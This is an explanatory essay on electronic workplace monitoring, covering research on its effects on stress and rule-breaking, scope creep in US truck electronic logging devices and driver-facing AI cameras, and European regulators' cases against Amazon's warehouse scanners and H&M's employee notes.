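Siegel and colleagues argue that even small effects matter when people are monitored for hours a day over many years. This may be right, but it assumes that the stress persists, and people might get used to being monitored. Siegel's group also estimated that the true correlation with stress varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.18, which is larger than the average correlation. Monitoring may therefore do no harm in some workplaces and considerably more harm than the table suggests in others.

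Part of the spread in results comes from how researchers did the studies. Siegel's group found no correlation between monitoring and stress in laboratories (0.00), but a correlation of 0.16 in real workplaces. Laboratory participants are often students doing short or simple tasks. In one study they put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes, and in another they folded paper aeroplanes. Their jobs were not at stake, so it isn't surprising that the monitoring did not trouble them much.

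Workplace studies have the opposite weakness. Many took place in call centres, where the work is repetitive and tightly controlled with or without monitoring. The Office of Technology Assessment raised this problem in 1987, using the example of directory assistance. A computer timed the operators but also sent them the next call as soon as a line was free, and nobody could say which caused the stress. A field correlation of 0.16 may partly reflect how unpleasant the job itself is. The effect of monitoring alone probably lies between the two figures, nearer to the higher one for people whose pay depends on the monitoring data.

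### Monitoring and rule-breaking

Employers monitor people partly to stop them from breaking rules, but across eleven samples, Siegel and colleagues found slightly more rule-breaking with monitoring, at a correlation of 0.09. All but one of those samples came from the field, where employers whose staff steal or loaf have more reason to install monitoring, so the misconduct could have led to the monitoring.

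Chase Thiel, a professor of business ethics at the University of Wyoming, and several colleagues tried to determine whether monitoring causes rule-breaking or is a response to it. They first surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. Monitored employees reported more rule-breaking, including stealing office equipment, damaging property and working slowly on purpose, but their employers might have introduced monitoring because of such behavior. The researchers then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those who expected surveillance cheated more.

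Thiel told IT Brew that the cause may be a weakened "sense of agency" rather than resentment. He said that under badly designed monitoring, people can stop feeling morally responsible for their choices because they see the system as in charge of right and wrong. The effect was strongest where managers treated employees poorly and monitored them often.

Siegel and colleagues instead suggest that employees read monitoring as a sign of distrust and retaliate. If that is why people cheat, an employer could prevent it by giving a good reason for the monitoring. If people cheat because they no longer feel responsible, a good reason may not be enough, and the employer would have to leave them some real decisions. Thiel's experiment is good evidence that expecting to be monitored can cause cheating, but it does not establish why, and doing a set of tasks for a researcher is very different from working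 in a long-term job. The experiment is also not wholly independent of Siegel's meta-analysis, which included work on deviance by Thiel's group.

People also learn to satisfy the count without doing the work. Rosenblat and colleagues describe call-centre workers who talked to an answering machine and recorded the conversation as a sale. Less drastically, employees focus on what the system measures and neglect the rest. Siegel's group cites this as one reason monitoring might not raise overall performance.

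### The case for monitoring

The averages for performance combine good and bad monitoring practice, and some studies of good practice do find gains. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) tracked employees over time and found that shorter gaps between assessments were associated with better call quality. Carroll (2006) combined earlier studies of monitoring used for feedback and also found a positive link with performance. In a field experiment that Siegel's group cites, airline captains cut their fuel consumption, especially when they had a definite target. This case suited monitoring better than most because the captains were skilled, the measure was close to what the airline wanted, and nobody benefits from wasted fuel.

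However, feedback may increase stress and reduce job satisfaction. In the samples that Siegel and colleagues examined, monitoring with feedback had a correlation of 0.27 with stress and −0.31 with job satisfaction, compared with −0.02 and −0.10 for monitoring without feedback. These would be the largest effects in the analysis. But all of the samples without feedback in that comparison came from laboratories, and nearly all of those with feedback came from workplaces, so the difference may only reflect the difference between laboratory tasks and real jobs. The figures with feedback also rest on four samples for stress and two for satisfaction.

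Another argument for monitoring is that it serves safety and administration. In the conference version of their meta-analysis, Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 with task performance when monitoring served these purposes, against 0.08 when it served appraisal and −0.05 when it came with no stated reason. The first figure has a wide interval, from 0.03 to 0.36, and concerns task performance rather than injuries. Testing the safety argument properly requires accident records, which researchers have examined for electronic logs in trucks.

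At some of the workplaces that the Office of Technology Assessment studied, employees thought monitoring was a fairer basis for evaluation than a supervisor's impressions. Westin found that acceptance often depended on whether employees agreed that the standards, the measurement and the use of the results were fair, and that they usually reached this agreement in discussions before the monitoring began. Only about a third of the organisations that used the figures to evaluate individuals followed what he considered fair policies. Thiel's group reached a similar view 35 years later, writing that monitoring "can prevent accidents, boost performance, and improve overall wellbeing" when employers use it well (quoted in Advisory Board, 2022). They advise employers to present it as a way to empower people rather than punish them.

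The advice is sensible, but it depends heavily on how the employer describes the monitoring. Workers who accept a system because it is meant to help them are relying on that purpose not to change.

### When the purpose changes

Almost none of this research follows a system whose purpose changed. Most studies compare monitored people with unmonitored people, and experiments that give participants a reason for the monitoring do not change it partway through. Siegel and colleagues planned to compare monitoring meant to benefit the employer with monitoring meant to benefit the employee, but found too few studies of the second kind to do so for stress or satisfaction.

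The nearest substitute is to compare systems that have different purposes. Ravid and colleagues found that employees' attitudes were roughly neutral towards monitoring for administration and safety (0.05) and worse where it served appraisal (−0.20). With no stated reason the estimate was −0.27, though its interval included zero. This is weak evidence that an employer who moves a system from safety to appraisal will lose some goodwill, because the comparison is between different workers in different jobs, and the 0.05 and −0.27 estimates rest on only three samples. The comparison also doesn't capture the effect of breaking a promise. Employees who have been told for two years that a system is only for safety may well react worse to appraisal than people who expected it from the first day.

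*Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees' Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025) compared developmental and preventive monitoring, using data collected from 223 employees in China at two points in time. Both kinds were associated with better performance, partly because monitored employees had more confidence in their own abilities. This result is more favourable than those of the meta-analyses, and it counts against the idea that only developmental monitoring can work. However, the study did not follow a change from one purpose to the other.

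In 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek reported four experiments on surveillance by AI. People who believed that an algorithm was evaluating them felt less autonomy than people who believed that a human was, and in two experiments they also performed worse. In the last experiment, participants imagined working in a call centre. Those told that the algorithm would help them develop objected less than those told that it would evaluate them. The stated purpose therefore seems to matter for AI monitors too, which gives employers a reason to say that monitoring is for development, however they later use the data.

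The only evidence here that tracks employers over time is much older, and it does not point towards creep. Westin surveyed his 110 organisations in 1982–84 and again in 1985–86, and the share that used computer statistics to evaluate individuals had not risen. By the second survey, more of them had formal standards and let employees see their results. Two or three years is a short time, and employers were describing their own conduct, but the result gives reason to question the assumption that employers will always use data against employees if they can.

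A better study would find an employer about to change a monitoring system's purpose at some sites but not others, and measure stress, trust and performance at all of them before and after the change. This design would still miss changes that nobody announces. Ravid's classification depends on the purpose the employer communicates, so a researcher who had asked the bank's clerks about the black box might have recorded it as a check on the computer long after managers had begun to time the clerks. The clerks would have had no new reason to feel stressed or dissatisfied, even though a manager could have used the figures to decide who got a raise.

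## Electronic logs in trucks, from safety rule to management tool

Since December 2017, most US truck drivers who must log their working hours have had to use an electronic logging device, a recorder connected to the truck's engine. Its stated purpose is to keep exhausted drivers off the road. Unlike the bank's black box, the device has a purpose and some data limits set out in public law. Those limits mainly restrain the government, and trucking companies (known in the industry as carriers) have built many management tools on the same hardware.

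### Tired drivers and false logs

Federal rules have restricted truckers' hours since the 1930s. According to *‘Data Driven’ Review*, an essay on a book by Karen Levy of Cornell University, truckers, their employers and their customers have evaded the rules ever since, whenever they got in the way of making money. Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) says drivers may work up to 14 hours a day and drive for up to 11 of them. The 14 hours include time spent waiting at warehouses. Most interstate drivers are paid by how much they haul, so these delays cost them money.

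According to Land Line, a magazine for owner-operators (drivers who own their trucks), paper logs recorded time in 15-minute steps. A driver who had waited three hours to unload could easily recover the lost time by writing that the day had begun three hours later than it had, and a roadside inspector would have had trouble proving otherwise.

The safety case for electronic logs rests on the claims that fatigue causes crashes and that drivers who break the hours rules are more dangerous. On the first, the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20 per cent of bus and large-truck crashes, though *Large trucks*, a summary from the insurer-funded safety institute IIHS, calls the true share uncertain. On the second, IIHS cites surveys in which drivers who broke the rules were more likely to have fallen asleep at the wheel in the past month.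 It also cites a national study of truck crashes in which truck drivers with hours or logbook violations were more likely to have set off the crash. Both findings are correlations, and drivers who falsify logs may also be careless in other ways that a better log won't correct.

Congress mandated electronic logging devices in 2012, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, issued the rule three years later. FMCSA's *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (2015) predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. The agency estimated annual benefits of about $3.0 billion and costs of $1.8 billion. But $2.4 billion of the benefits came from less paperwork, and about $0.6 billion, a third of the rule's cost, came from fewer crashes.

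### What the device records

The compulsory record is modest compared with what carriers now collect. J. J. Keller's *Electronic logging device (ELD)*, a compliance guide, lists eight items: the date, the time, the truck's location, engine hours, miles, and the identities of the driver, the vehicle and the carrier. The device records them whenever the driver changes status, for example from driving to off duty, and at least once an hour while the truck is moving.

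Electronic logs normally record a truck's location to within about a mile. When drivers use their trucks for private trips, such as going to a restaurant in the evening, the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) requires a less precise hourly record. The device leaves engine hours and miles blank and rounds its coordinates to one decimal place, which locates the truck only to within a radius of roughly ten miles. An inspector can then see the driver's general area but can't identify the specific places the driver visited, such as a clinic or bar.

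This is data minimisation built into the equipment, and it's well designed, but it has two gaps. First, drivers get the personal-use setting only if the carrier has switched it on for their account, and FMCSA requires new accounts to start without it. Second, the blurring applies only to the official hours record. A device may also capture street addresses as long as it does not transfer them to law enforcement, and there is no similar restriction on transferring them to the employer.

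### Limits that bind the government

Congress limited how data from the devices may be used. Under the statute (text published by FindLaw), the Secretary of Transportation may use the data only to enforce motor carrier safety and related regulations. The Secretary must also ensure that enforcement personnel use it "only for the purpose of determining compliance with hours of service requirements". A police officer at a roadside inspection may therefore check whether a driver has driven for more than 11 hours, but shouldn't use the same file to infer that she was speeding.

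Drivers doubted that use of the data would stay limited to hours of service. In September 2016 the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association argued its challenge to the rule before a federal appeals court, where one of the judges raised the possibility that enforcement would expand to other purposes. Overdrive's *Will enforcement use ELD data for purposes beyond hours of service?* reports that the government's lawyer replied that a departmental policy of December 2015 expressly limited use of the data to hours of service.

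The statute also protects drivers from their employers, by requiring regulations to ensure that nobody uses a device "to harass a vehicle operator". FMCSA defines harassment narrowly. A carrier harasses a driver if it acts on information from the device, or from technology inseparable from it, in a way that it knew or should have known would make the driver break the hours rules or drive while ill or fatigued. A driver can file a complaint, and FMCSA can fine the carrier for the harassment as well as for the safety violation that it led to. The agency also requires a mute function, so that messages do not wake a driver in the sleeper berth, and requires the original record to be kept when anyone edits a log.

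If a dispatcher sees that a driver has 20 minutes of legal driving left and orders her to deliver a load an hour away, that is harassment. Suppose the dispatcher instead goes through six months of her logs, finds that she covers fewer miles a day than her colleagues, and gives her the worst-paid loads. The definition does not cover this unless the carrier should have known that the pressure would make her drive tired or over her hours. The statute's limit on use does not protect her either, because it applies only to the Secretary and enforcement personnel. Carriers must keep the records for at least six months so that inspectors can check them, with no maximum retention period.

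Congress knew that electronic logs could be used for management. Notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile preserve the statute's earlier wording, which banned harassment and then added that the devices "may be used to monitor productivity". The 2012 Act removed that sentence but did not ban the practice. What followed is scope creep by the plain definition, because the hardware came to be used for more than the purpose in the law. It fits Koops's definition less well, because anyone who read the old statute could have foreseen the management use, and truckers did foresee it and went to court.

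### What carriers built on top

Levy spent years among truckers, at trade shows, law offices and truck stops, to write *Data Driven* (2022). In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, a summary of the book, she compares the mandate to a law requiring every worker to carry a phone that only has to make calls. Nearly every phone on sale also has a camera, GPS and an internet connection, so in practice the law would require workers to carry smartphones.

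In many trucks the compulsory log is one module of a "fleet management system" that also shows the office, in real time, the truck's speed, its fuel use and whether the driver has left the recommended route. A dispatcher can use this to assign the next load before the driver has reported in, and a manager can compare drivers and score them on fuel use or hard braking. Managers can also use the hours logs themselves. *Utilization of the American Truck Driver* (2020), a paper from MIT's logistics centre, applied machine learning to six months of raw logs to find where management could "control and improve driver utilization". The law requires the logs so that drivers will rest, but they had become a means of getting more work out of drivers. Drivers would also welcome some of the resulting changes, such as shorter waits at warehouses.

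Levy writes that insurers also want the data, as do firms that sell truckers services such as overnight parking reservations; the trucking press described a "gold rush". She calls this arrangement surveillance interoperability. Governments, employers and outside firms have different goals, but each one's monitoring makes the others' cheaper. For example, a carrier that has had to buy the device has little reason not to use it for management too.

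The phone comparison makes the mandate's role in this look clearer than it is. Devices of this kind were first sold as productivity tools, and many of the largest carriers had installed them for that purpose years before the law required them. Carriers also do not have to buy the full system. FMCSA's *ELD Oversight Report* (2023) describes basic devices with minimal functions that need no subscription, and others that cost a few dollars a month. However, the carrier chooses the device, and the driver has to accept it. Levy also reports that regulators expected many firms to buy the fuller systems and based some of their cost-benefit calculations on those systems.

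Levy's preferred remedy is to require that the functions be kept separate, so that a device bought for compliance could not also serve as a management tool. She says regulators discussed such a limit without success. It would have directly addressed the gap in the law. The strongest objection to it is based on what happened on the roads.

### Fewer hours violations, but not fewer crashes

The University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices* describes how supply-chain and economics researchers Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller tested the mandate. They used data from four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes between January 2017 and September 2018. Eight large carriers served as a control group because they had installed the devices long before, so the mandate changed little for them. If bad weather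 or heavy traffic had made 2018 more dangerous for everyone, these carriers' records should have worsened too. The researchers then looked at how much small carriers' records differed from those of the control group.

Carriers with a single truck had 43 per cent fewer hours violations after the mandate. They also had 26 per cent more violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding, following too closely and changing lanes too often. Small carriers' crashes did not fall and may have risen.

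The three had published earlier results in MH&L News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, which show how small and large firms differed. The figures below for unsafe driving and crashes show the change in weekly averages between roughly the first eight months of 2017 and the same period in 2018.

| Carriers | Inspections that found an intentional hours violation | Unsafe-driving violations | Crashes |
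|---|---|---|---|
| Independent owner-operators | From 10.6% to 6.0% | Up 43.4% | Up 11.6% |
| Two to six trucks | Improved | Up 18.6% | Up by a similar amount |
| Large carriers | Almost no change | Up 6.5% | Slightly down, not statistically significant |

These raw counts would rise if more small carriers began operating, which may be why the later estimate for unsafe driving is lower. When the researchers adjusted for freight volumes and newly registered carriers, their conclusion about crashes still held.

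Their explanation is that drivers made up for lost time. A driver with 600 miles to cover in the ten hours left on the clock, for example, must average 60 miles an hour, and another hour's delay at the warehouse raises that to 67. The driver could have hidden the delay in a paper log, but with the electronic device can recover the lost earnings only by driving faster or skipping a break. In an unrepresentative industry survey that Levy cites, 78 per cent of drivers said that after the mandate they felt more pressure to keep driving when they thought it better to stop. Call-centre employees also satisfied the measure and neglected the rest of their work, but when drivers do so they put other people's lives at risk.

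The evidence that hours violations fell and unsafe driving rose is strong for a study without random assignment, because both changes were largest among the carriers that had the most to change. The evidence that crashes rose is weaker, because it covers less than nine months after the mandate began, and one-truck firms may differ from the eight very large carriers in ways that no adjustment accounts for. The figures do undermine the prediction of 1,844 fewer crashes a year, since small carriers should have shown the clearest gains if the devices had worked as the regulator expected.

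By contrast, CCJ's *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate* reports a "very dramatic decrease" in speeding violations across the industry. An analyst named Bryan found it by comparing the eight months before strict enforcement began in April 2018 with the eight months after. He credited the tracking systems that carriers had bought along with their logging devices, because drivers slow down when the office can see their speed. His "before" period includes more than three months in which the mandate already applied, so his comparison is a poor test of the mandate. Still, both findings could be right, because industry totals include fleets whose managers watch speed, whereas an owner-operator with one truck often has no manager. If so, the management use that Levy criticises prevents some of the speeding that the mandate encourages, and separating it from hours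 logging would reduce safety.

Five years after strict enforcement of the electronic log mandate began, the government still could not confirm that it had made the roads safer, according to FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues*. Overdrive's *New truck crash stats show safety improved* reports that deaths in crashes involving large trucks fell from 5,959 in 2022 to 5,478 in 2023 and 5,340 in 2024. But the devices were compulsory throughout those years, so they can't explain the decline on their own.

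Some of the logs are being falsified again. In December 2022 a truck rammed a bus on a Virginia motorway and killed three people. FreightWaves' *FMCSA told to strengthen ELD requirements* reports that federal investigators blamed the truck driver's fatigue and found that fake electronic logs had contributed. On 12 November 2026 FMCSA announced the removal of 133 devices from its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. Lockridge's (2026) *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* reports that the agency alleged some providers ran a support line that carriers could call to erase driving time. Other logs showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, because someone had shortened the driving time but not the distance. Manufacturers certify their own devices, and the American Trucking Associations, the industry's main lobby, wants outside certification. The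 fraud weakens the best evidence for the mandate, because inspections count a well-falsified log as compliant.

FMCSA has meanwhile begun to examine the limits on driving hours as well as the devices that record them. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Hours of Service Pilot Programs* (2026) describes two trials due in 2027. One would let drivers pause the 14-hour limit, and the other would let them split their rest more freely. Drivers who could pause the limit would have much less reason to speed after a long wait, and the pause would require no additional data about them.

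### Cameras that watch the driver

Carriers have mostly collected more data instead. A logging device can show that a driver has been on duty for nine hours, but not that his eyes are closing. Cameras with AI analysis can check for that, and Levy describes systems that monitor drivers' eyelids for signs of tiredness. Such a camera is an AI monitor in the terms used here, and the federal mandate does not require one.

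Driver-facing cameras have spread despite years of resistance from drivers. Deeley Insurance's *Growing Acceptance of In-Cab Camera Technology* reports a 2025 trade survey in which 35 per cent of fleets had dashcams that face both the road and the driver, up from less than 25 per cent in earlier surveys. In *It's about safety, not a peep show* (August 2026), the transport lawyer Klepper calls driver-facing cameras a standard part of many fleets' safety programmes.

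In June 2026 the camera company Netradyne launched a system whose AI agents start and carry out the follow-up to a detected risk. Earlier versions only identified the risk and chose a response. *Netradyne Intelligence Uses New AI agents to Automate Response* (Lockridge, 2026) describes agents that give drivers recognition and write performance reports for executives. Netradyne calls this a move to systems that "actively drive what should happen next". A report to executives is a management record, even if it comes from the same camera that warns a driver who is about to fall asleep.

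One good argument for driver-facing cameras is that the footage can clear drivers of blame. Transport Topics' *Inward-Facing Cameras Rate Low With Drivers* describes 2023 research by the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the industry's research body. Legal and insurance experts estimated that the footage, where it exists, clears the driver in 52 per cent of insurance claims and 49 per cent of lawsuits. Drivers who had the cameras still rated them an average of 2.24 out of 10 in the same research. Approval was 87 per cent higher where carriers used the footage for specific, proactive safety measures, but even an 87 per cent increase on that average would raise it to only about 4.2.

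Drivers and the experts agreed that, as far as possible, only safety managers should see the footage. The experts also preferred that cameras save a clip when something happens rather than record all the time. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a technical limit, a Teletrac Navman dashcam with a privacy mode that keeps the driver-facing camera off by default. The fleet turns the camera on only to investigate a persistent problem, but AI detection of events continues in this mode. That leaves less footage to reuse, but the detected events can still feed a driver's performance score, which may matter more than the video to a driver worried about his job. Outside company policies, the main constraints are state laws on wiretapping, biometric data and notice. In *Fleets, cameras, and AI*, Scirica (2026) warns carriers that these laws differ from state to state.

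In 2026, ATRI set out to test whether the cameras prevent crashes. CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* reports that ATRI is asking carriers for safety figures from before and after they installed the systems. ATRI is also asking whether they use the cameras for discipline and whether they turn on a privacy mode when drivers are off duty, so it may learn which uses of the footage go with fewer crashes. But the carriers volunteer the data, and those whose cameras made no difference have less reason to reply.

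## Amazon's warehouse scanners and H&M's interview notes

US trucking law restrains inspectors far more than it restrains employers. The GDPR applies to employers too, so a European regulator can ask a company why it needs each thing it records about its staff. Regulators in France and Germany have asked Amazon to justify the data it collects through handheld scanners in its warehouses. Courts in both countries let Amazon keep collecting the data, although the French court objected to how long the company stored it. Hamburg's regulator had an easier case against the clothing chain H&M, whose managers had kept notes on employees' illnesses, family troubles and religious beliefs.

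### How a stock scanner records a worker

Amazon needs to know which shelf a toaster is on before it can send it out, so the employee who stores the toaster scans it and its location, and the employee who later fetches it scans it again. The scanner also gives each employee instructions, so the system has to identify who is holding it. Each scan therefore records who handled which item, where and when. In a podcast from the German research network DFN (2023), the presenters explain that software then attaches each step to the employee's profile.

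Amazon can work out how fast someone is working just by subtracting the time of one scan from the time of the next, and a long gap shows that they have stopped. The call distributors of the 1980s produced records of telephone staff in much the same way, as a by-product of connecting calls.

Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, a legal commentary on the French case, reports that Amazon tracked 43 quality indicators. A supervisor could look up an employee's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items scanned in the past hour and any interruptions. Amazon kept all of this for 31 days, both as raw data and as hourly, daily and weekly statistics. If an employee accumulated too much idle time, or their weekly performance fell by more than 10 per cent, Amazon sent an "awareness letter" to discuss whether they needed retraining. Disciplinary sanctions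 followed some of these letters.

Amazon therefore used the same scans to manage stock, move people between tasks, plan shifts, train staff and appraise them every week. This is not obviously scope creep in Koops's sense, because Amazon acknowledged all of these uses. But the French regulator found that until April 2020 Amazon had not made sure that temporary workers received its privacy policy before it began collecting their data, so they had less chance to know about these uses. In 2019 Amazon's French warehouses had 21,000 temporary workers and 6,200 permanent employees.

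### Three indicators and their thresholds

The regulator, the Commission Nationale de l'Informatique et des Libertés (CNIL), began investigating after press reports about the warehouses, and also received complaints from employees. It inspected two sites in November 2019 and looked closely at three indicators, which applied to "direct tasks" that employees carry out with the scanner, such as storing, picking and packing.

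| Indicator | What triggers it | Amazon's reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| "Stow machine gun" | An employee who is storing items scans one less than 1.25 seconds after the last | Someone working that fast may not have inspected the item or may have put it in the wrong place |
| "Idle time" | A scanner is inactive for ten minutes or more | The equipment may have failed, or the employee may need help or be taking an unauthorised break |
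| "Latency under ten minutes" | A scanner is inactive for between one and ten minutes | Supervisors cannot check in person that thousands of people start on time and return promptly from breaks |

The idle-time indicator is the easiest to defend, but it also shows the problem most clearly. Suppose a scanner records nothing from 10:00 to 10:12. The conveyor may have jammed, or the employee may have been comforting a colleague or smoking. The data is the same in each case, so a supervisor who wants to know the reason has to ask, and the employee has to account for those 12 minutes.

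### What CNIL accepted and what it found excessive

CNIL accepted that the very heavy constraints on Amazon's business and the company's high performance targets could justify a scanner system, according to *Employee monitoring* (2024), the regulator's summary of its decision of 27 December 2023. CNIL also accepted that supervisors needed precise, real-time information about individual employees to help them or move them to another task.

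CNIL still rejected the three indicators. Amazon relied on "legitimate interest", a GDPR provision that lets a company process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate aim and the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh that aim. CNIL accepted quality and safety as legitimate aims but pointed out that Amazon already had many other real-time indicators for pursuing them. According to Wolters Kluwer, CNIL reasoned that employees can reasonably expect some supervision, but not tracking of their actions to the nearest second. It also objected that the two inactivity indicators might require employees to justify any interruption, however short.

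CNIL's reasoning is stronger on inactivity than on speed. Despite its alarming name, the "stow machine gun" indicator is meant to slow people down, and an employee who takes two seconds over each item never triggers it. CNIL was concerned that catching hasty scans required constant monitoring of all the others. But Amazon had to scan every item anyway to know where it was, so dropping the indicator would have removed a warning but little data.

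CNIL's other main objection was to retention, where it applied data minimisation to each purpose. A supervisor can use the live data and some weekly totals to help someone who is struggling now. Weekly statistics for each employee are enough to plan next week's teams or decide who needs training, because an employee who keeps making the same mistake for lack of training will show up in them. None of these purposes required every detail of the past month.

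If an employee scans 100 items an hour for 35 hours a week, Amazon would accumulate about 15,500 timed scans from them in 31 days. Keeping only weekly totals would reduce these to four or five numbers for each measure. A manager could still tell from the totals whether the employee was good at the job, but could no longer look up what the employee was doing at 3:40 on a Tuesday three weeks earlier.

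CNIL fined Amazon France Logistique, the subsidiary that runs the warehouses, 32 million euros. This was 3 per cent of Amazon's turnover in France, according to the law firm BCLP's *Employee monitoring lessons from CNIL's EUR 32M fine against Amazon France Logistique* (2024). In setting the amount, CNIL considered how many people the system covered and how continuously it put them under pressure. It also reasoned that this pressure contributed directly to Amazon's profits and gave it an advantage over other online shops. A smaller part of the case concerned video surveillance. Amazon had not properly informed staff and visitors about the cameras, and several people shared one account with a weak password to use the surveillance software.

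### Amazon's reply and its appeal

Amazon called CNIL's conclusions "factually incorrect" and said warehouse management systems were standard in the industry. It said the speed indicator gave people time to inspect items and to reach and twist safely, and the idle-time indicator helped teams spot problems that could endanger operations or safety. But it promised to drop the speed indicator and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30. During the procedure it also offered to cut data retention from 31 days to seven, according to Wolters Kluwer. CNIL still fined Amazon because none of these changes had been in force when the inspectors came.

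The offers weaken Amazon's case for the old settings, because a company that can run its warehouses with a 30-minute threshold and a week of data would have trouble showing that it had needed a ten-minute threshold and a month of data. But companies under investigation often give up things they believe they are entitled to, and Amazon maintained that its practices had been lawful.

Amazon appealed in March 2024 to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which ruled on 23 December 2025 that all three indicators were lawful. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*, the court found that the speed indicator did not require anyone to work at a particular pace and only flagged intervals short enough to suggest a mistake. It considered the idle-time indicator proportionate because the alert came only after more than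 ten consecutive minutes of inactivity, not after shorter or more frequent pauses.

The court and CNIL seem to have understood the latency indicator differently. According to CNIL's summary, the indicators of inactivity let Amazon monitor any interruption on a direct task at any time. The court treated latency as measured only immediately before and after scheduled breaks. Under the court's description, an employee who stopped for seven minutes in the middle of the morning would not trigger the indicator, but one who came back from lunch seven minutes late would. If that description is accurate, the indicator is much closer to an ordinary punctuality check, and the court's conclusion is hard to fault.

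The court agreed with CNIL about retention. Under the GDPR, a company must be able to show that it complies with data minimisation, and Amazon had not shown why it needed to keep each indicator for 31 days. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of national rulings, notes that Amazon had kept all the indicators for the same period even though they served different purposes. The court called this "serious negligence" and set the fine at 15 million euros. Amazon had not contested the findings about temporary workers and cameras.

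The court kept the limit on storing the data, which may be the more important one. An idle-time alert that a supervisor reads at once and the system then deletes can help fix a conveyor but has few other uses. If the alert stays on file for a month, it can also support a warning letter. Stored scans also allow a supervisor to reconstruct the short pauses that the indicators ignore, since the file contains the time of each scan. But the ruling left Amazon free to bring back the speed indicator and the ten-minute threshold, and it came more than six years after the inspections.

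### Why a German court allowed continuous data

The data protection commissioner of Lower Saxony had examined the same kind of scanner at Amazon's logistics centre in Winsen, near Hamburg. The commissioner concluded that Amazon's continuous collection of employee performance data was unlawful and issued an order prohibiting it. Amazon sued, and on 9 February 2023 the Administrative Court of Hanover ruled in its favour. Heuking's *Unlimited Monitoring of Employees?!* (2023), a law firm's note on the judgment, explains that the company could use the scanners to track employees' work steps from the arrival of goods to their dispatch.

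The court accepted that Amazon needed current figures on individual workers to direct the flow of goods and decide whom to train. It also thought the figures gave managers an objective basis for feedback and personnel decisions, a benefit some office workers had seen in computer monitoring in the 1980s. The monitoring was not secret, and in the court's view it measured people's work, not their private conduct. The next day, the commissioner responded in LfD Niedersachsen's *Urteil zur Beschäftigtendatenerhebung bei Amazon Winsen* (2023) that employees' personality rights, which in German law include control over information about oneself, outweighed the company's interests.

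The Hanover ruling and CNIL's decision ten months later addressed different questions, although they appear to conflict. Lower Saxony's order targeted continuous collection itself, so the court had to decide whether Amazon could run its warehouse that way at all. CNIL let Amazon continue the collection and keep its real-time data, but objected to three ways of analysing the data and to the month-long file. If Lower Saxony had ordered Amazon to delete individual scans after a week, the court could have upheld the order without questioning how the warehouse worked.

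CNIL and the Hanover court also disagreed about how much it harms people to be timed all day. CNIL regarded continuous pressure as a harm in itself and counted it against Amazon when it set the fine. The Hanover court gave more weight to the system's openness and the fairness of measured feedback. Research offers some support to both, since the effect of monitoring on stress varies greatly between workplaces. The Conseil d'État later moved the French position closer to the German one on what Amazon may collect.

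Correctiv's *Nach Urteil zur Mitarbeiterkontrolle bei Amazon* reports that Lower Saxony's commissioner appealed against the judgment. The contents page of the commissioner's annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2023*, still lists employee data protection at Winsen as insufficient.

### The notes at H&M's service centre

H&M's German online business was based in Hamburg, so Hamburg's data protection commissioner, Johannes Caspar, had jurisdiction over its service centre in Nuremberg, which had several hundred employees. Caspar's office announced its findings on 1 October 2020.

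When employees returned from holiday or sick leave, even after a short absence, their team leaders held a "Welcome Back Talk" with them. Afterwards, the team leaders often recorded details such as holiday experiences, symptoms and diagnoses. Some also recorded details from casual conversations, such as family problems and religious beliefs. From at least 2014, managers stored these notes permanently on a network drive, where up to 50 other managers could read some of them. Some entries covered an employee's troubles over a long period. H&M combined the notes with detailed evaluations of each person's work to build profiles, which managers used in employment decisions.

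Return-to-work talks have a legitimate purpose, since an employer may need to know that someone who has had a back operation can't lift boxes for a month. German law also requires employers to offer help with reintegration to anyone who has been ill for more than six weeks within a year, though the employee may decline. But the manager only needs to write down "no lifting until May", because the diagnosis adds nothing the manager can act on. After an employee's holiday, the manager doesn't need to record anything.

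Consider a hypothetical example of how such a file could grow. A team leader asks about an employee's sick child and makes a note to remember to ask again. The team leader changes jobs and passes the notes to a successor, who has never met the employee and is glad of the background. A year later, the successor has to recommend someone for promotion, opens the file, and reads that this employee is often needed at home. This sequence fits Koops's definition closely. Each step is small, the first is kind, and nobody has to announce that the company now considers employees' family lives in promotion decisions.

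The notes came to light in October 2019, when a configuration error made the drive accessible to everyone in the company for several hours. Caspar's office learned of it from press reports, ordered H&M to freeze the contents of the drive and then demanded a copy, which came to about 60 gigabytes. The office also questioned witnesses, who confirmed what the notes suggested.

Caspar fined H&M 35.3 million euros for practices that had gone on for years before the exposure revealed them, not for the exposure itself. His office considered it an especially serious intrusion on employees' rights to combine research into their private lives with a running record of their work. H&M apologised, agreed to pay the employees considerable compensation, appointed a new data protection coordinator and introduced monthly reports on data protection. The regulator gave it credit for these steps.

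### Too much detail, or no purpose at all

Nearly every record Amazon collected served some purpose, so the dispute was about the level of detail, in seconds, minutes and days. CNIL could tell Amazon to use weekly totals without stopping it from shipping parcels. Less detail would not have made H&M's notes acceptable, because H&M had given its employees no purpose for most of the information it held, and their diagnoses had no place in promotion decisions even as weekly summaries.

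That makes H&M's case the easier one to judge. Hamburg's fine against H&M was more than twice Amazon's fine as reduced on appeal, although H&M's case concerned several hundred employees at one site and Amazon's concerned thousands across France. The comparison is rough, because different authorities set the fines and the GDPR ties the maximum to a company's turnover.

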